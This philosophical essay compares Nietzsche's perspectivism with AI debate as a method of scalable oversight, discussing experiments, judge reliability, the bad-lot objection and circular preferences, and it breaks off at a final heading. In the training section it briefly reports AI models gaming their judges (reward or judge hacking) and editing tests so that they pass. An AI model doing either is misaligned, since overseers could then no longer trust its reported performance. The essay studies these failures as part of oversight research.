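# Can Comparing Rival AI Answers Reach the Truth Without an Outside Standard? Nietzsche's Perspectivism and AI Debate

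## The question, and how AI debate works

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems. Two AI models argue over the answer to a question, and a judge, who may know less than either of them, decides which is right. Researchers want to use the method on questions whose answers nobody can simply look up, so its value depends on whether comparing rival answers can lead towards the truth without an outside standard. Friedrich Nietzsche, the nineteenth-century German philosopher, had a similar idea about human knowledge. He held that all knowing happens from some perspective, a standpoint with its own interests, concepts and blind spots, and that objectivity grows as people consider the same thing from more and different perspectives. Philosophers call this view perspectivism.

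In one example of AI debate, two language models (programs that have learned to write from large amounts of text) argue about United States policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. One argues that a market existed and that the government restricted it. The other argues that there was only exploratory research. The person responsible for both models does not know which is right, and a third model, weaker than the other two, must choose.

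Carro, Mester and colleagues used this question in an experiment reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). They wrote a true and a false statement on each of 100 subjects, drawn from ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Two copies of a strong model, Claude Opus 4.5, defended the two statements. In some experiments people without the relevant expertise judged the debates, and in others less capable models did. Both kinds of judge have a perspective too, because they bring prior beliefs to such a question. For example, someone who believes that supersonic aircraft never existed will lean towards the research answer before reading the debate.

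### Why models judge other models

The supersonic question has an answer in the archives, but much of what AI models now produce has no such record to check it against. This matters most during training. Developers improve language models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces an answer, the answer is scored, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In mathematics and coding, a program can score the answer by comparing it with a known solution or running the code against tests. In other areas, it usually cannot. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) cites an estimate that 56.4% of real use of language models is open-ended, such as advice, brainstorming, explanation and fiction. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes the same difficulty in expert work, where an automatic score captures less of what matters about the result as models take on larger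 engineering and research tasks. Even in coding, a model may learn to edit the tests so that they always pass.

People could do the scoring instead. But human labels are expensive, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, and developers typically collect them in advance, so the labels may describe the behavior of an earlier version of the model. Many developers therefore use another model to do the scoring. In one common arrangement, an AI judge assesses each answer against a rubric, a list of explicit criteria for quality, and a formula combines the assessments into a single reward. The drawback, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), is that training then depends heavily on the quality of the judge.

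Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) expect this dependence to grow. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they think that reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the rewards, could become the dominant way to train models on tasks without known answers. They write that it would be natural to let each generation of models judge the training of the next. The judge would then usually be weaker than the model it judges, and the stronger model could learn to exploit any systematic mistake in the judge's verdicts. Researchers call this failure reward hacking, or judge hacking when it happens in a debate.

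Scalable oversight is the general problem of how a supervisor can evaluate and steer a more capable system. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) requires any solution to stay reliable even when the supervisor could not reproduce the reasoning being assessed.

### Debaters, critics and judges

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed to meet this condition by having AI systems argue against each other. Two models state their answers, then take turns making short statements to convince a human, who picks the winner. The hope is that a person who could not find the flaw in an answer alone may still recognise it once an opponent points it out. More broadly, debate is an oversight method in which AI systems argue against each other and a judge, either a person or a model, decides who is right. The judge is often less capable than the debaters.

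In some versions of AI debate, one model proposes a single solution and a critic tells the judge what is wrong with it. Kenton and colleagues use the same model in both roles, with different instructions for each, and a smaller model as judge. The judge gives eight separate verdicts on each exchange. If six favour the solution, the model that proposed it receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25, so the critic's reward rises with each verdict against the solution. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the solution, and both models can win, so the critic acts more as a checker than an advocate.

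To test whether opposition helps, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. Carro and colleagues assign their consultant the true statement in one run and the false one in another, and let the judge ask questions. Elasky and colleagues consider forced advocacy an unfair handicap, because a consultant may argue badly for an answer it would not endorse. Their consultant defends a solution it produced itself. When a consultant is instead assigned its answer, part of debate's apparent gain over consultancy may come from the consultant's weakness.

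### Discussion that ends in a vote

Many papers use the word "debate" for a way of generating answers, which Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, separates from debate for oversight. In this kind of debate there is no judge. Several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, and the group's answer is often the one most of them end up with.

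The two arrangements could lead to truth in different ways. A discussion group does better than its members if they change their minds in the right direction, or if the vote cancels out individual mistakes. In a debate before a judge, neither debater has to concede, and the result depends on what the judge learns from watching them.

We can therefore infer little about one arrangement from evidence about the other. *Debate or Vote* (2025) measured how much of the group version's benefit came from discussion and how much from pooling several answers. Across seven tests, a small model (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) averaged 72.0% alone, while a majority vote without discussion averaged 76.9%. Voting accounted for most of the discussion method's gains. This weakens the case for using discussion among models to improve their answers, but a single judge hearing two opposed debaters has no majority vote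 to use instead.

Qian looked at whether models in a group change their minds. Committees of two or three models discussed 50 questions of political and social opinion, under instructions to be friendly, neutral or hostile. At least 70.7% of replies declared strong agreement under friendly instructions, compared with at most 19.3% under hostile ones. But the models rarely changed their positions. In every configuration, a model ended with the option it had started from in more than 90% of comparisons. Because these questions have no correct answer, keeping a position was not a mistake, and the experiment did not measure whether discussion improves answers. It does show that a heated transcript is poor evidence that any model has reconsidered.

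Some designs fall between the two. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instruct their models to stop defending fixed positions and work together to find the crux, the specific point their disagreement depends on. This is still oversight because a non-expert model gives the verdict, but the debating models no longer have an incentive to win. The judges were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate.

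### Three kinds of outside standard

Two witnesses to a collision disagree about whether the traffic light was red. The complaint that there is no external standard for deciding between them can mean three things.

It might mean that no *fact* makes one account true and the other false. That would be wrong in this case, because the light was some colour at that moment, whether or not anyone can now find out which.

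More plausibly, it means that there is no *check*, no procedure that can reveal the fact. A recording from a camera on the corner would be a check. If the camera was broken, the fact still exists, but there is no check. Irving and colleagues give the example of two debaters who cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin, because even excellent arguments would have no connection to how it landed.

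Or the complaint might be that there is no *neutral referee*, a judge with no standpoint. Even a magistrate with no stake in the case has a standpoint, because she has expectations about how drivers behave and what an honest witness sounds like. A neutral referee would have to weigh the two accounts without such expectations, and it is hard to say what that weighing would consist of. But a check doesn't require a neutral referee, since two partisan viewers can watch the same recording and both see that the light was red.

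Nietzsche's argument concerns the neutral referee. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Nietzsche*, he rejected the idea of a view from nowhere and replaced it with a revised kind of objectivity, which people approach gradually by using each perspective to overcome the limits of others. Scholars have long disputed whether he also doubted that there are facts. Some stress the passages in which he seems to deny truth, while others stress the many places where he claims that his own views are true.

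Anderson (1998), in *Truth and objectivity in perspectivism*, argues that even without a neutral referee, a perspectivist can rely on internal reasons, which have force by the standards of a rival perspective as well as one's own. Suppose that both witnesses remember a bus crossing the junction from the side just before the crash. The witness who says that the light was green then has a reason, by her own standards, to doubt her account, and that reason doesn't depend on a standard outside both accounts.

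Researchers on AI debate mostly assume that there is a fact to find, and they do not need a neutral referee either. Their judges are people with prior beliefs or small models with biases that other researchers have documented. The intended uses of debate lack a way to check the answer, and debate is supposed to make up for part of that lack. The missing referee and the missing check are separate problems, so one can agree with Nietzsche that everyone judges from some perspective and still expect debate between AI models to fail. The two subjects are in any case only loosely linked. Chang (2024), in *Unlocking the Wisdom of Large Language Models*, invokes Nietzsche in a single sentence, to support a system in which models work towards "reasonableness" by comparing perspectives. Beyond such passing mentions, comparing Nietzsche's perspectivism with judged debate means drawing an analogy between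 two separate literatures.

### The answer key

The supersonic question suited Carro and colleagues because they already knew the answer. In nearly all experiments on debate, researchers choose questions with known correct answers, called the ground truth, hide those answers from the judge, and count how often the judge's verdicts match them. Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming problems, where a solution is correct if it passes a set of tests, and 120 visual puzzles, where a solution must exactly reproduce a hidden grid. Kenton and colleagues used competition-style mathematics problems with reference answers.

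An answer key is a check available to the experimenters but not to the judge. Keys contain mistakes, so a key is not the same as the truth. Elasky and colleagues found that most available tests were unsuitable, either because models had already nearly solved them or because the labels were unreliable. Without a good key, though, nobody could say whether a judge was right 60% of the time or 50%.

Researchers are developing debate for tasks where nobody would have an answer key. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that if correct labels existed for a task, a developer would train on them directly and would not need an AI judge. They used their own labels only to measure results, except in one comparison run that shows how well training goes when the labels supply the reward. The tasks they have in mind include summaries of very long documents, open-ended research, and trade-offs between values.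 A developer training a model on such tasks would see how often the judge approved of its answers but not how often the answers were right, and so could not tell when approval and accuracy had diverged or when to stop training.

The answer key also affects what counts as honesty in an experiment. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) observes that, in a test with labelled answers, lying amounts to defending the answer marked wrong. On some questions the debaters don't know the truth either. A model could then argue sincerely for something false, or argue against its own view and happen to be right.

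It is therefore uncertain how far results from questions with an answer key apply to questions without one, and Elasky and colleagues call the transfer of their own findings a hypothesis. One reason for caution is that answers to questions with a key can usually be partly checked. For example, a critic who claims that a program fails can name an input on which it fails, and even a weak judge may be able to work through that input. Someone who criticizes a piece of career advice may have nothing comparable to offer.

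## What Nietzsche means by objectivity

Nietzsche proposed his alternative to a neutral referee in *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), a book about where moral values came from and what they are worth. The last of its three treatises is about the ascetic ideal, the belief that the best life is one of self-denial. Most scholars treat section 12 of that treatise (cited as III 12), which is little more than a page long, as his main statement of perspectivism.

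### The argument of III 12

Nietzsche begins with philosophers who deny whatever seems most certain. The ascetics of the Vedanta, a school of Indian philosophy, declared the body an illusion. He detects some of the same spirit in Immanuel Kant, who held that reality has a side that reason cannot comprehend. He mocks these philosophers but says that people who seek knowledge should not be ungrateful to them. He thinks that seriously trying to see the world the other way round develops a skill the intellect will need for its future "objectivity". Nietzsche puts the word in quotation marks because he is about to change its meaning.

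For Nietzsche, objectivity is the ability to control one's "pro and contra", one's leanings for and against, and to shift them in and out. An objective person therefore knows how to make the differences between perspectives and "affective interpretations" useful for knowledge. Affects, in Nietzsche's psychology, are emotional states such as love, anger and fear, each of which brings a tendency to react in a certain way. He rejects the idea that objectivity is disinterested contemplation, which he calls an absurdity.

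Suppose a councillor has to decide whether to close a village school. She notices the long bus journey and the age of the youngest children when she thinks as a parent would, and the leaking roof and empty desks when she thinks as the council's treasurer would. Nietzsche would say she becomes more objective by learning to take up each concern, see what it brings to her attention, and put it down again, not by ceasing to care about either. The difference between the two concerns is useful because the parent's worry about the journey may send her back to the treasurer's figures to look for the cost of the buses.

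Nietzsche's main opponent here is Arthur Schopenhauer, from whom he quotes the description of a "pure, will-less, painless, timeless" knower. Boddicker (2021), in *Knowledge (Erkenntniss) and Affect in Nietzsche*, explains that by "will" Schopenhauer meant all wanting, fearing, loving and hating. Schopenhauer thought that the intellect exists to serve the will, and that every emotion distorts what the intellect perceives. For example, we see only faults in our enemies and only merits in our favourites. He concluded that a person sees things correctly only when the will falls silent and the person becomes, for a while, "the clear eye of the world".

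Nietzsche turns this image against Schopenhauer. He argues that nobody can conceive of such an eye, because it would have to look in no particular direction and would lack the active, interpreting forces that turn seeing into seeing something. At the end of the section he adds a separate objection, that even if people could switch off all their affects, doing so would "castrate the intellect."

The eye is only an analogy, and the fact that an eye has to point somewhere does not show that a mind has to want something. To support that further claim, Boddicker draws on the philosopher Paul Katsafanas, who argues that our drives and feelings determine which features of a situation stand out to us. If nothing stood out to an inquirer, they would have no reason to examine one thing rather than another. Nietzsche can also accept Schopenhauer's observation about enemies and favourites. If hatred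 hides a man's merits, Nietzsche would have us look at him again with a different feeling, rather than with no feeling as Schopenhauer recommends.

The section's best-known sentence follows from this. Nietzsche writes that there is only perspectival seeing and only perspectival "knowing", and that the more affects we allow to speak about a matter, and the "more eyes, different eyes" we know how to use on it, the more complete our "concept" of it and our "objectivity" will be. For Nietzsche, the eyes have to be different, so a second parent with the same worry about the bus adds little. They also have to look at "one and the same matter", and we need the skill to use them.

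### Who does the comparing

In III 12, the person who compares perspectives takes up each side herself and feels its pull, rather than listening to two parties as a bystander. Boddicker quotes similar advice from other books. In *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), Nietzsche praises the ability to have or not have one's affects at will, and to sit on them as one sits on a horse, or often on an ass. In his 1886 preface to *Human, All Too Human*, he tells the "free spirit" to gain control over its For and Against and to display one and then the other, as its higher goal requires.

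AI debate divides this work among several parties, and neither the debaters nor the judge need ever have held both views. A judge would come closer to what Nietzsche describes by trying out each case in turn and asking how the evidence would look to someone who believed it. But Nietzsche gives no reason to think that hearing two speeches has the same effect as having held each view for a time.

If a person can control her affects, something in her must do the controlling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that III 12 assumes some kind of self that stands back from particular drives, although Nietzsche elsewhere ridicules the belief in such a self. Scholars disagree about how to reconcile the two. Brian Leiter and Matthias Risse emphasise the ridicule, and deny that any part of a person can stand apart from her basic drives and direct them. Sebastian Gardner thinks that Nietzsche's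 other doctrines commit him to such a self despite the ridicule. If Leiter and Risse are right, one of the person's own drives compares the perspectives, and it has leanings too. Even on Gardner's view, the person comparing them has purposes of her own. So III 12 does not bring back a neutral referee, and it leaves open who should assess the judge's own judgments.

### Knowledge or health?

Boddicker reports that Ken Gemes argues III 12 is not about knowledge. According to Gemes, Nietzsche wrote the *Genealogy* to cure readers made ill by their repressed drives, and perspectivism is an injunction to express as many drives as possible. Nietzsche discusses knowledge and objectivity because his opponents value them above everything else. If he can shake their confidence in these values, he may free them from the ascetic ideal.

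Much of the surrounding text supports Gemes. In the next section Nietzsche calls the human being the sick animal, and the whole treatise reads like a diagnosis. But Nietzsche addresses III 12 to his readers as knowers, and says that differences between perspectives can be useful for knowledge. Boddicker accepts that health was Nietzsche's overriding concern but, following Christopher Janaway, sees no conflict between this and a concern with knowledge, since a view about how drives can express themselves healthily may include a view about how to do philosophy. Gemes's reading also leaves out control. Someone whose drives all express themselves at once does not have her pro and contra in her power, because she cannot disengage any of her drives.

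### Concepts or feelings?

Scholars who do think the passage is about knowledge disagree over what a perspective is. In the 1998 paper on internal reasons, Anderson treated perspectives as schemes of basic concepts that organise experience, an idea with roots in Kant. Christianity would be one example. Boddicker objects that Nietzsche writes about affects throughout the passage and is arguing against Schopenhauer, who wanted to silence them. On Boddicker's reading, perspectives are the emotionally charged ways of perceiving and thinking from which worldviews such as Christianity grow.

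The wording favours Boddicker, but it raises a difficulty, which Katsafanas illustrates with a juror in a murder trial who cultivates rage, sympathy, a desire for revenge and a desire to forgive. It is hard to believe that these conflicting emotions will help him weigh the evidence. Boddicker replies that Nietzsche wanted to learn how moral values arose, and was not offering a method for solving murders. Feelings are part of the evidence about the origin of values because, in Nietzsche's view, feelings produced them.

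Boddicker illustrates this with Nietzsche's parable of the lambs and the birds of prey. The lambs call the birds evil and conclude that whoever is least like a bird of prey must be good. The birds reply that they have nothing against the lambs and even love them, since nothing is tastier. A reader who laughs has briefly taken the birds' side, and may notice that her admiration for meekness is less secure than she thought. Paul Rée, whose history of morality Nietzsche criticises, never tried to take an opposing side like this. He assumed that selflessness is good and then looked for its origins.

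If Boddicker is right, III 12 has little to do with factual questions, such as whether there was a market for supersonic aircraft, and the comparison with AI debate fits moral questions better. However, Nietzsche writes that there is *only* perspectival knowing, without limiting this to morality. Anderson (2024), in *Nietzschean Perspectivism*, takes this literally and gives values a much larger role than in the earlier paper.

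One of Anderson's cases comes from archaeology. In 1971, Breternitz and colleagues described an ancient burial at Gordon Creek, Colorado, that held an unfinished projectile point, the tip of a hunting weapon. Because the skeleton was a woman's, they found the object "difficult to explain" and suggested it would make better sense as a knife or scraper, which they considered typical women's tools. Haas and colleagues (2020) later cited this as an example of archaeologists misreading evidence that women hunted. *The Myth of Man the Hunter* (2023), a survey of ethnographic records, then found that women contributed to hunting in most of the foraging societies it covered.

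The Gordon Creek case shows that values can affect how trained observers classify an object, so Katsafanas's juror may gain something from a change of perspective after all. He would view the evidence as the prosecution does and then as the defence does, which is more orderly than stirring up every emotion he can. Anderson thinks anthropologists would quite probably have scrutinised such interpretations sooner if more of them had been women. A new perspective helped people see what the projectile point beside the skeleton was, but they could correct the mistake only because they still had the object to look at again.

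### Does truth depend on perspective too?

Nietzsche rejected a neutral referee, but that does not settle whether he also rejected facts. In *Nietzsche was not a relativist*, Higgins discusses Nietzsche's notorious remark that there are no facts, only interpretations, and argues that he rethought truth without abandoning it. The remark comes from Nietzsche's notebooks, and nobody knows which of the notes he meant to publish.

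In *Nietzsche's Epistemic Perspectivism*, Hales (2020) finds two doctrines in Nietzsche. One is that a claim is true or false only within a perspective. Hales uses "perspective" to mean a practice for forming beliefs, such as science, with its rules for collecting data and testing theories. People can still be wrong on this view, because a claim can be false by the standards of a practice even if everyone who follows the practice believes it.

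The other doctrine is a method for gaining understanding. Hales compares it with Descartes, who rejected scepticism as a theory but used doubt as a method. Understanding, unlike knowledge, comes in degrees, and even a false theory can increase it. Ptolemy placed the earth at the centre of the heavens but still understood something about how the planets move. Copernicus, who moved the sun to the centre but kept circular orbits, understood more, and Kepler, who replaced the circles with ellipses, understood more again. The London Underground map distorts distances, yet it helps a visitor more than an accurate map would. Hales mentions two philosophers who disagree that falsehoods contribute in this way, Sullivan and Khalifa. They argue that an idealised model is never a better source of knowledge than a more accurate one.

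III 12 supports the method much better than the doctrine about truth. Nietzsche says there that our concept of a matter becomes "more complete", which can happen by degrees, but he doesn't say that truth is relative. Hales has to take the evidence for that from elsewhere, including a line in *Human, All Too Human* denying that there are "absolute truths". Different eyes also have to look at the same matter. If each perspective had only its own truths, it would be unclear why combining them should improve our concept of a single thing. As Hales points out, one can accept the method and reject the doctrine.

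Maudemarie Clark and Brian Leiter read Nietzsche as a naturalist, a philosopher who wants philosophy to be continuous with the sciences. Knoll, in *Nietzsche’s Perspectivism as an Epistemological and Meta-Ethical Position*, sets out Clark's argument. The early Nietzsche believed that a statement is true only if it matches things in themselves, as they are apart from any knower. Since nobody can compare a statement with things in themselves, he concluded that we have no truth. He later came to think that the idea of a thing in itself is incoherent, so ordinary statements about the world we experience can be true without matching one. Knoll similarly argues that an interpretation of history or morality is always relative to a point of view but may still correspond to what it describes.

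This reading explains why the different eyes can share an object, and why Nietzsche accuses Plato, in *Beyond Good and Evil*, of standing truth on her head. It fits less well with his suggestion in the same book that physicists see nature as obeying laws because they have democratic instincts and like equality before the law. He readily concedes that his own alternative is also an interpretation. Leiter groups Nietzsche with Hume and Freud, and a Nietzsche of that kind should have shown physics more respect. Still, Clark's distinction is the most useful one for thinking about debate, because it lets someone give up the neutral referee and still say that the light was red.

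### The self-refutation objection

If all knowledge belongs to some perspective, so does perspectivism itself, and people with other perspectives seem to have no reason to accept it. Hales traces this objection back at least to Arthur Danto, who put it as a dilemma. If perspectivism is true only within a perspective, it can be false in others. If it is true regardless of perspective, it refutes itself, because at least one truth is not perspectival.

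Anderson's 1998 reply, as Boddicker summarises it, relies on internal reasons. People with different perspectives often share standards for a good theory, such as simplicity, fit with experience and freedom from contradiction. Two rivals of perspectivism, metaphysical realism and Kantianism, both need the concept of a thing in itself. Realists believe that we can know things in themselves, while Kantians believe that they exist but we cannot know them. Nietzsche argues that the concept is incoherent. Realists and Kantians regard incoherence as a defect, so their own standards give them a reason to prefer a theory without the concept.

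The reply depends on Nietzsche being right about things in themselves, which many philosophers would dispute. It also works only on people who share the standard. The ascetic philosophers of III 12, who delight in turning reason against itself, might not mind a contradiction. People can also share a bad standard. If two rivals trust the same unreliable record, one may give the other an excellent internal reason to believe something false. Anderson avoids this problem by defining truth as meeting our standards for knowledge. Researchers on AI debate can't do the same, because they want the judge to choose the answer that matches the facts.

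In the later paper, Anderson develops the idea using Bernard Williams's account of reasons for action. For Williams, a reason is internal if a person could reach it by sound deliberation from what she already cares about. Such deliberation can include correcting false beliefs, talking to other people or imagining her situation afresh, and Williams accepted that no fixed boundary separates rational thought from inspiration and conversion. Anderson thinks that reasons for belief work in much the same way. If so, people with very different views can give each other reasons more often than one might expect, but it also becomes harder to tell a reason from mere persuasion. For example, a councillor who changes her mind after meeting a tired six-year-old on the school bus may have learned something about the journey, or the child may just have charmed her.

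Hales and Boddicker also reply to Danto's charge that perspectivism contradicts itself. Hales replaces "everything is perspectival" with "everything true is true in some perspective", which allows some claims, including perspectivism, to be true in all perspectives. This removes the contradiction but gives a Platonist no reason within Platonism to accept perspectivism. Boddicker denies that perspectivism is a perspective, because it is a claim about how to inquire and not an emotional orientation. This also answers the charge without giving an opponent any reason to agree.

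### What "more complete" leaves open

Anderson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the gradual approach to objectivity with the word "asymptotically", as a curve approaches a line that it never reaches. Nietzsche did not use that word in III 12. He wrote that our concept becomes "more complete" as we use more eyes, and he named no limit towards which it moves.

A numerical example illustrates the difference. Suppose we could score a concept's completeness from 0 to 1, and every new perspective raised the score. After *n* perspectives, the score might be 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which gives 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, approaching 1. Or it might be 0.6 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ), which gives 0.3, 0.45, 0.525 and so on, rising every time but never passing 0.6. Or there may be no such scale, because a subject such as the history of morality has no last aspect to discover. Nietzsche's sentence is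 compatible with all three possibilities.

Elsewhere Nietzsche gives reasons to doubt that there is a single complete description of the world to approach. Anderson considers A. W. Moore's argument that such a description is possible in principle. Someone in Mountain View can truly say that San Francisco is 39 miles away, and someone in Riverside can truly say that it is 434 miles away. A map explains why both are right. Moore argues that we could do the same for any set of true perspectives, by finding one account of the world that shows how they can all be true together. His argument assumes that the world is unified and determinate enough to allow for one account. Anderson thinks Nietzsche would flatly reject this assumption, and cites a passage in *The Gay Science* where Nietzsche says that the total character of the world is chaos. Moore offers no further argument for the assumption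 and Anderson offers none against it, so the dispute is left unresolved.

A more complete concept also does not guarantee a correct verdict. A detective can keep learning true things about a suspect and still arrest the wrong person. Nietzsche promises a fuller view of the matter, but not that people who compare perspectives will agree, or that they will be right if they do.

### Peirce and Longino on agreement

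Charles Sanders Peirce, an American philosopher of the same period, did predict agreement. In "The Fixation of Belief" (1877) he compared four ways of settling an opinion. People can cling to what they already believe, until they notice that others believe something else. A state or church can impose a doctrine, until its subjects notice that people in other countries and centuries have held different ones. Or people can discuss the question freely and adopt whatever seems agreeable to reason. Peirce thought this better than force, but he complained that it makes inquiry something like the development of taste, in which opinions follow fashion.

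Peirce preferred the method of science because it settles questions by something outside us, "upon which our thinking has no effect". He held that real things affect everyone's senses according to regular laws, so anyone with enough experience who reasons enough about it will reach the same conclusion. In "How to Make Our Ideas Clear" (1878), he gave the speed of light as an example. Scientists measured it by several unrelated methods and at first got different results, but the results moved closer together as each scientist improved his method.

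Peirce therefore has an explanation for convergence that III 12 lacks: the measurements agree because they are all measurements of light. Without such a cause, agreement may show only that the participants have similar tastes. Anderson quotes Williams's related point that when scientists converge, the best explanation should ideally include the fact that their answer represents how things are. People might also come to agree about ethics, but Williams thought that how things are would not have guided them there.

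Helen Longino, a philosopher of science, is closer to Nietzsche. According to Anderson, she sees objectivity as a property of a research community, not of individual scientists who have rid themselves of bias. In her view, evidence alone does not determine which theory to accept, so scientists also rely on virtues such as simplicity, and social values influence what they count as simple. Scientists cannot remove these values, and if they tried, they would only stop noticing them. They do better to maintain a variety of perspectives whose holders criticise one another's assumptions.

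Besides variety, Longino's *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) requires recognised places for publishing criticism, a community that changes its beliefs in response, intellectual authority that qualified members share equally, and shared standards to which critics can appeal. Without these standards, a critic could only say that she sees things differently. They play the same role as Anderson's internal reasons, with the advantage that they are public, so other people can tell whether someone has met a criticism or ignored it. Nietzsche's lone knower has nobody to tell her when she has been too lenient with one of her own perspectives.

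### Four conditions for convergence on the truth

Unless four conditions hold, people who compare perspectives will converge on the truth only by luck. Hales's examples from astronomy illustrate all four.

The world has to constrain every perspective, as Peirce required. Ptolemy and Copernicus disagreed about what lay at the centre, but neither could choose where Mars would appear on a given night, and a wrong prediction counted against either system. Nietzsche comes near this requirement when he asks for different eyes on the same matter, though he does not say how the matter could prove a perspective wrong.

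The perspectives also have to contain different mistakes. Ptolemy and Copernicus both built the paths of the planets out of circles. Someone comparing their systems could find many differences but not that mistake, and might have become more confident in circles because both astronomers used them. Nietzsche's "different eyes" help, but people with different interests, tempers and politics can still overlook the same mistake.

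Whoever compares the perspectives must be able to recognise an improvement. An astronomer who showed that a new theory predicted the position of Mars more accurately gave his rivals an internal reason to accept it, if they cared about accuracy and could follow the calculation. Nietzsche assumes that we can recognise improvements when he writes of eyes that we "know how" to use. Longino's public standards help people who already have some of this ability. In AI debate, the judge may be less capable than either debater, so we cannot assume that the judge has it.

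Finally, the comparison must be open to new answers. Even a fair contest between Ptolemy and Copernicus would have ended with a system built on circles, because neither system included Kepler's ellipses. Nietzsche leaves some room for new answers, since he thanks the ascetic philosophers for reversing familiar ways of seeing things. But a debate between two fixed answers can't admit a third, so if both are false, the judge will choose a false one.

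## What comparing answers can and cannot reveal

A debate between two false answers may look the same as one that a true answer won. The same worry applies to any method that compares answers with one another instead of with an answer key. One way to examine it is to ask whether the comparisons would have come out differently if the answers had been false. If not, no amount of further comparison will show whether the answers are true.

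### Scores from contests

Suppose that a bridge has collapsed and three models have each offered an explanation: a corroded cable, an overloaded lorry and a small earthquake. A judge hears many debates between each pair of explanations, and the same side does not always win. Statisticians often summarise results like these with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor *i* a score *s_i* and sets the chance that *i* beats *j* at

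P(*i* beats *j*) = exp(*s_i*) / (exp(*s_i*) + exp(*s_j*)).

If the cable scores 2, the lorry 1 and the earthquake 0, the cable wins 73% of its debates with the lorry and 88% of its debates with the earthquake, so the judge clearly favours the cable. But if the river had actually washed away the ground under a pillar, all three explanations would be false, and the percentages would not show it.

Adding a constant *c* to every score multiplies each exponential in the formula by exp(*c*), and this factor cancels. Scores of 102, 101 and 100 therefore give the same predictions as 2, 1 and 0. More debates would help measure the gaps between the explanations' scores more precisely, but they could not show whether the whole group was good or bad.

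Chess Elo ratings use the same formula in different units, with one unit of score worth about 174 rating points. If the average rating is 1200, the three explanations have ratings of 1374, 1200 and 1026. The cable explanation's rating of 1374 means only that it did well against the lorry and earthquake explanations.

The investigators could anchor the scale by adding a fourth explanation they already know to be good or bad. They would then learn something from how far the others scored above or below it, but they would need a separate check to know whether the fourth was good. Even the order of the three depends on the judge. A judge who likes technical vocabulary would produce scores just as tidy as those of a judge who understands bridges.

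### The best of a bad lot

Philosophers of science have argued over a version of this problem in inference to the best explanation, the practice of believing whichever available hypothesis best explains the evidence. Bas van Fraassen objected in 1989 that the chosen hypothesis may only be the best of a bad lot. *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997), which van Fraassen co-wrote, restates the objection. Even if the best explanation is generally true, we can choose only among the explanations somebody has thought of, so we need a further premise to conclude that the best of those is true.

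A better judge cannot make the list of candidates more likely to include the true explanation. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the list includes it, and that the judge picks it 90% of the time when it does. The judge's choice is then true 54% of the time. A perfect judge would raise this only to 60%, and if the list had just a 40% chance of including the truth, even a perfect judge would be wrong more often than right.

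In *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, Dellsén divides the replies into two groups. Revisionary replies accept that the rule of inference needs reformulating, while reactionary ones hold that the objection is fallacious, incoherent or misguided. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, reformulates the rule so that people may infer the best explanation only once they have certain justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations. This usually happens fairly late in an inquiry. An experienced bridge inspector might meet this condition, but the less capable judge in an AI debate often won't.

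Shaffer (2021), in *Van Fraassen's Best of a Bad Lot Objection, IBE and Rationality*, argues that the objection requires that the truth always be more likely to lie among the explanations nobody has considered. This strong claim is probably false of bridge collapses, since engineers have seen most of the ways bridges fail. But Dellsén describes a more modest version, in which we may have no reason to think that any of the available explanations is true. That is still a problem for someone who has only a ranking of those explanations.

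One could also reply that it is unfair to blame comparison, since every form of inference goes wrong when it starts from poor material. That may mean the judge didn't reason badly, but the developer still doesn't know whether the answer is true.

Iranzo (2001), in *Bad Lots, Good Explanations*, rejects an assumption behind the whole dispute, that we are justified in believing an explanation only if it is better than its rivals. A diver who inspects the pillar and finds the ground gone has a reason to believe the flood explanation even if nobody has proposed another. This seems right where inspection is possible, but it doesn't help a judge who has only the rival answers.

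Some questions avoid the bad lot because one of the available answers must be true. If one debater says that the cable failed and the other says that it didn't, one of them is right. The paired statements that Carro and colleagues used had the same advantage. So does a debate in which a critic argues that a proposed solution is wrong, since the judge must choose between "right" and "wrong". But learning that the cable did not fail is much less useful than learning why the bridge fell.

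### Preferences that run in circles

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the judge's preferences fit on a single scale. If the cable answer usually beats the lorry answer, and the lorry answer usually beats the earthquake answer, then the cable answer must have the highest score and should usually beat the earthquake answer, but AI judges' preferences do not always follow this pattern.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found circular preferences in all four of its test scenarios when GPT-4-Turbo compared the outputs of different models. These were generally more common when the models were closer in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, had more of them throughout, perhaps because it could not tell good outputs from bad ones and relied on its biases instead. *ELSPR* (2025) notes that earlier researchers tried six templates for the judge's instructions, with limited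 improvement.

If the cable beats the lorry 70% of the time, the lorry beats the earthquake 70% of the time, and the earthquake beats the cable 70% of the time, each explanation wins as many debates as it loses. The best-fitting scores are then all equal, just as they would be if the judge had no preferences, even though it has three strong ones. The result of a knockout competition would depend largely on the draw. The earthquake would probably win if the cable met the lorry first, and the cable would probably win if the lorry met the earthquake first.

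If quality is a single scale, a judge who prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A has made at least one mistake. We can know this without an answer key, even if we can't tell which of the three verdicts is wrong. But the absence of such circles is little evidence that a judge is good, since a judge who always chose the longest answer would never produce one.

### Google's tournaments of hypotheses

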